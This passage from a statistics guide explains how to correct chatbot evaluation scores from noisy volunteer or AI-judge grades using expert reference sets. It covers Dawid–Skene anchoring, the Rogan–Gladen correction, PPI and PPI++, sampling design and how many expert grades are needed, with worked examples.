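### Known answers inside the Dawid–Skene model

A team can anchor the Dawid–Skene model by putting expert grades directly into it. Anchoring fixes the probability that a response is good at 0% or 100% for each response the experts graded, and EM updates only the others. It also determines which latent class is the good one.

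In the tax example, a single expert grade can reverse the result. Starting from the majority vote, EM estimated that Ana had graded every answer correctly and that five of the six answers were good. Suppose an expert finds that answer 2 is bad. Ana and Ben both passed it, so their passes become weaker evidence, and answer 4, which received the same three grades, becomes doubtful. EM then converges to Chloe's solution, and the chatbot's score falls from 83% to 33%. With so few grades, a mistaken expert grade would distort the score just as much.

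Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used anchoring to build VGGSounder, a set of 15,446 short video clips labelled with what people can see and hear in them, such as a barking dog. Four computer vision experts labelled 417 clips as a reference set, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk labelled the whole collection. The researchers then combined the labels as follows:

1. Rank the annotators by their accuracy on the reference clips, and keep the three best for each clip.
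2. Fix the labels of the reference clips in the Dawid–Skene model.
3. Start each annotator's confusion matrix from the errors that annotator made on the reference clips.
4. Give in-house experts a strong prior, worth 50 imagined correct labels, so that the model trusts them from the start.

The anchored model still systematically deleted too many labels for common sounds such as wind and speech, and the researchers used a Gemini model to restore them. Volunteers with expertise in computer science also corrected 3,616 clips. The final labels' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on the reference clips.

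Anchoring does little when the model's classes reflect something other than quality. Suppose five volunteers judge the 2,200 answers by length alone, as in the earlier example, and experts grade 200 of them for correctness. The model still fits the other 2,000 answers best by sorting them into long and short, and these outweigh the 200 anchored answers. It estimates that the volunteers are right about 86% of the time. Comparing the volunteers' grades directly with the experts' on the 200 answers would show that the volunteers pass half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones.

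### Correcting the pass rate

That direct comparison is the basis of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to grades, it is

share of good responses = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The volunteers in the example pass 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Their pass rate would therefore be 40% if every answer were bad and 90% if every answer were good. The observed 70% is 30 points of the way along that 50-point range, so the estimate is

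(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 60%

Hanada and Futami make the same correction to individual grades, but they estimate the error rates without experts.

The denominator, d, measures how well graders distinguish good responses from bad ones. Dividing by it magnifies errors. A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a two-point error in the result when d is 0.5 and a ten-point error when d is 0.1.

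The error rates are estimated from a small sample, so they are uncertain. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, account for this uncertainty by simulation. They draw a plausible sensitivity, specificity and pass rate, apply the formula, and repeat 10,000 times for each grader. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the corrected score is.

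### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the average volunteer grade and adds the average of the expert grade minus the volunteer grade in the reference set, so it doesn't need the error rates. In the example, the experts passed 120 of the 200 answers and the volunteers passed 140, so the average difference is −20/200, or −10 percentage points. The estimate is 70% − 10% = 60%.

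Its standard error has two parts. The volunteers' pass rate on the other 2,000 answers has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000 = 0.000105. The difference between expert and volunteer is −1 for 32 answers, +1 for 12 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 44/200 − 0.1² = 0.21, and the variance of its average is 0.21/200 = 0.00105. The standard error is therefore

√(0.000105 + 0.00105) = 0.034

This gives a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades. Increasing the number of additional volunteer-graded answers from 2,000 to 20,000 would still leave a standard error of 3.3 points.

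A refined version called PPI++ gives the volunteers' grades less weight when they are less informative. For pass/fail grades, a simple calculation achieves practically the same result. Experts passed 77% of the answers that the volunteers passed (108 of 140) and 20% of those that the volunteers failed (12 of 60). Applying these rates to the whole dataset gives

0.70 × 77% + 0.30 × 20% = 60%

All these methods give 60% here, as do the 200 expert grades on their own. They differ in precision.

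| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.8 |
| Expert grades alone | 3.5 |
| PPI | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 3.0 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the expert grades alone. PPI++ does better, but 270 expert grades would achieve the same precision without the volunteers. For this purpose, all the volunteers' work therefore adds as much precision as about 70 more expert grades.

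### Tests with AI judges

The order in the table holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass/fail grades and large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the cheap grader is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. The proof requires the reference set to be a random sample.

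They also tried the methods on visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena, treating the votes as the truth and two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, as the cheap graders. For each of three pairs of chatbots, they used a random tenth of the votes as the reference set. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 votes in each reference set alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the AI judges, whose d was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

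Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives better estimates than human grades alone. If half the responses are good and noisy grades are unlimited, the noisy grader must be right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

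Gao and colleagues tested both anchoring and their version of Rogan–Gladen, using AI judges from 2024 or earlier on six datasets. Without human grades, the Dawid–Skene model estimated win rates better than the judges' raw verdicts on three datasets, about equally well on one, and worse on two. When humans had graded about 30% of the pairs, anchoring and Rogan–Gladen both generally beat the raw verdicts. The baseline was the raw verdicts, so the results don't show whether the human grades alone would have done as well.

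The same algebra applies to volunteers, but unlike an AI judge, a crowd is not a single, stable grader. If five volunteers grade each reference response and only one grades each of the others, the reference set measures the error rates of five volunteers' combined grades, which don't apply to the single grades. The measured error rates also don't carry over if the most dedicated volunteers grade the reference set and newcomers grade the rest.

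### Choosing the reference responses

If experts grade only the responses on which volunteers disagree, because those look the most doubtful, they will miss every response that misled all the volunteers, and only experts can reveal those mistakes.

Even grading equal numbers of passed and failed answers can give misleading estimates. Suppose experts grade 100 answers that the volunteers passed and 100 that they failed. They would find about 77 good answers in the first group and 20 in the second. Pooling all 200 answers gives an estimated volunteer sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 78%, when the true figures are 90% and 60%. The resulting estimate of the share of good answers is 84% with Rogan–Gladen and 69% with PPI.

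The selection does no harm if the analysis accounts for it. Weighting the groups by their real shares, 70% and 30%, gives 60% again. A team can therefore oversample the responses it is most curious about, as long as every response has some chance of selection and the team records that chance.

### A newer chatbot

Expert grades are expensive, so a team may want to reuse last year's reference set for this year's chatbot. Whether that works depends on what has changed since then.

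Suppose 80% of the new chatbot's answers are good, compared with 60% for the old one, and the volunteers still pass 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. They then pass 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates that 80% are good. PPI estimates 70%, because it subtracts the ten-point gap between the old chatbot's pass rate and its true share of good answers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, despite its lower precision.

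Now suppose the new chatbot is no better than the old one, so the true share is still 60%. Its mistakes are more convincing, though, which raises its pass rate from 70% to 78%, as in the earlier comparison of two equally good chatbots. PPI then gives an estimate of 68%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 76% because dividing by d doubles the eight-point rise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong this can go with AI judges. It compared two small AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. Two larger models judged the answers, and both were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (d of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.38 and 0.53). The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead.

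| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate reference sets | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ ranked the better model first, and it greatly overestimated that model's lead.

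Fiedler recommends estimating d for each system and publishing the difference. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee that shared error rates are safe to use. In mathematics, where the two models were almost exactly tied, the judges' d did not differ significantly between them, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points. Checking d for every new chatbot also takes new expert grades, which removes much of the saving the team hoped for.

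### Too few bad responses

If 95% of a chatbot's answers are good, a random reference set of 200 contains about ten bad ones. Suppose the volunteers mark six of the ten as bad. Their estimated specificity is 60%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 83%. If their sensitivity is 90% and they pass 87.5% of all answers, this range alone means that between 3% and 12% of the chatbot's answers could be bad.

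The uncertainty is far more harmful if the team applies the same error rates to a worse chatbot. If that chatbot has a pass rate of 70%, the estimated share of good answers could be anywhere from 6% to 73%.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad responses, then choosing how many more of each to collect. When sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high, the best ratio of bad to good reference responses is roughly

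(1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

where p is the observed pass rate. For the volunteers in the main example this is 0.86, or about 92 bad answers and 108 good ones in a set of 200. The difficulty is that nobody knows which answers are bad until an expert has graded them. Oversampling the answers that volunteers failed will find more, with the weighting described above. Writing bad answers on purpose is easier, but volunteers may catch invented mistakes more or less often than the chatbot's own.

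### Experts who disagree

Human graders often disagree at first, but Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or have a fixed way to settle their disagreements. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026), two experienced programmers sorted 500 code comments by what the comments revealed about the use of AI. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement (AC1) was 0.76 on the kind of task and 0.66 on what the AI had contributed.

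Both Rogan–Gladen and PPI estimate what share of responses the experts would pass, whether or not the experts are right. If one expert would pass 60% of the chatbot's answers and another would pass 50%, the corrected score is 60% or 50% depending on who graded the reference set. Collecting more volunteer grades doesn't reduce this difference, and the usual standard error doesn't include it. Having two experts grade the same reference responses separately, and calculating a corrected score for each, shows how much the score depends on the choice of expert. The experts can discuss their disagreements to reach a single grade, but the team should keep the original grades too.

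### How many expert grades to collect

A team may first want to know whether its volunteers are biased at all. Let b be the difference between the volunteers' pass rate and the experts', and D the share of responses on which their verdicts differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the number of randomly chosen responses that experts must grade is about

7.85 × (D − b²) / b²

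In the main example, D is 22%. Keeping it at that level gives the following numbers:

| Bias to detect | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 35 |
| 10 points | 165 |
| 5 points | 680 |
| 2 points | 4,300 |

Detecting a bias towards one chatbot takes more expert grades. In the earlier example of two equally good chatbots with pass rates of 70% and 78%, experts would have to grade about 590 responses from each to have the same chance of showing that the volunteers favoured the second.

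A team with 680 expert grades, enough to detect a five-point bias, may not need the volunteers to estimate the score. It can estimate the share of good answers to within about four points from the expert grades alone.

How much precision volunteer grades can add depends on the correlation r between the volunteers' verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited volunteer grades, PPI++ is only as precise as having 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert grades. If volunteers are right 80% of the time on both good and bad responses, combining their grades with 100 expert grades is as precise as having at most 156 expert grades when half the responses are good, 136 when 80% are, and 111 when 95% are. Volunteer grades therefore add the least precision when the chatbot is very good.

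In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a related limit for AI judges. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

When a team has very few expert grades, adding volunteer grades can make the estimate worse, because the team can't tell how much weight to give them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of PPI++. With n expert grades, volunteer grades help only if their correlation with the expert grades is at least 1/√(n/2 − 2). This minimum is 0.10 for 200 expert grades, 0.35 for 20 and 0.58 for ten. The volunteers in the main example have a correlation of 0.53 with the experts, so their grades would help a team with 20 expert grades but not one with ten.
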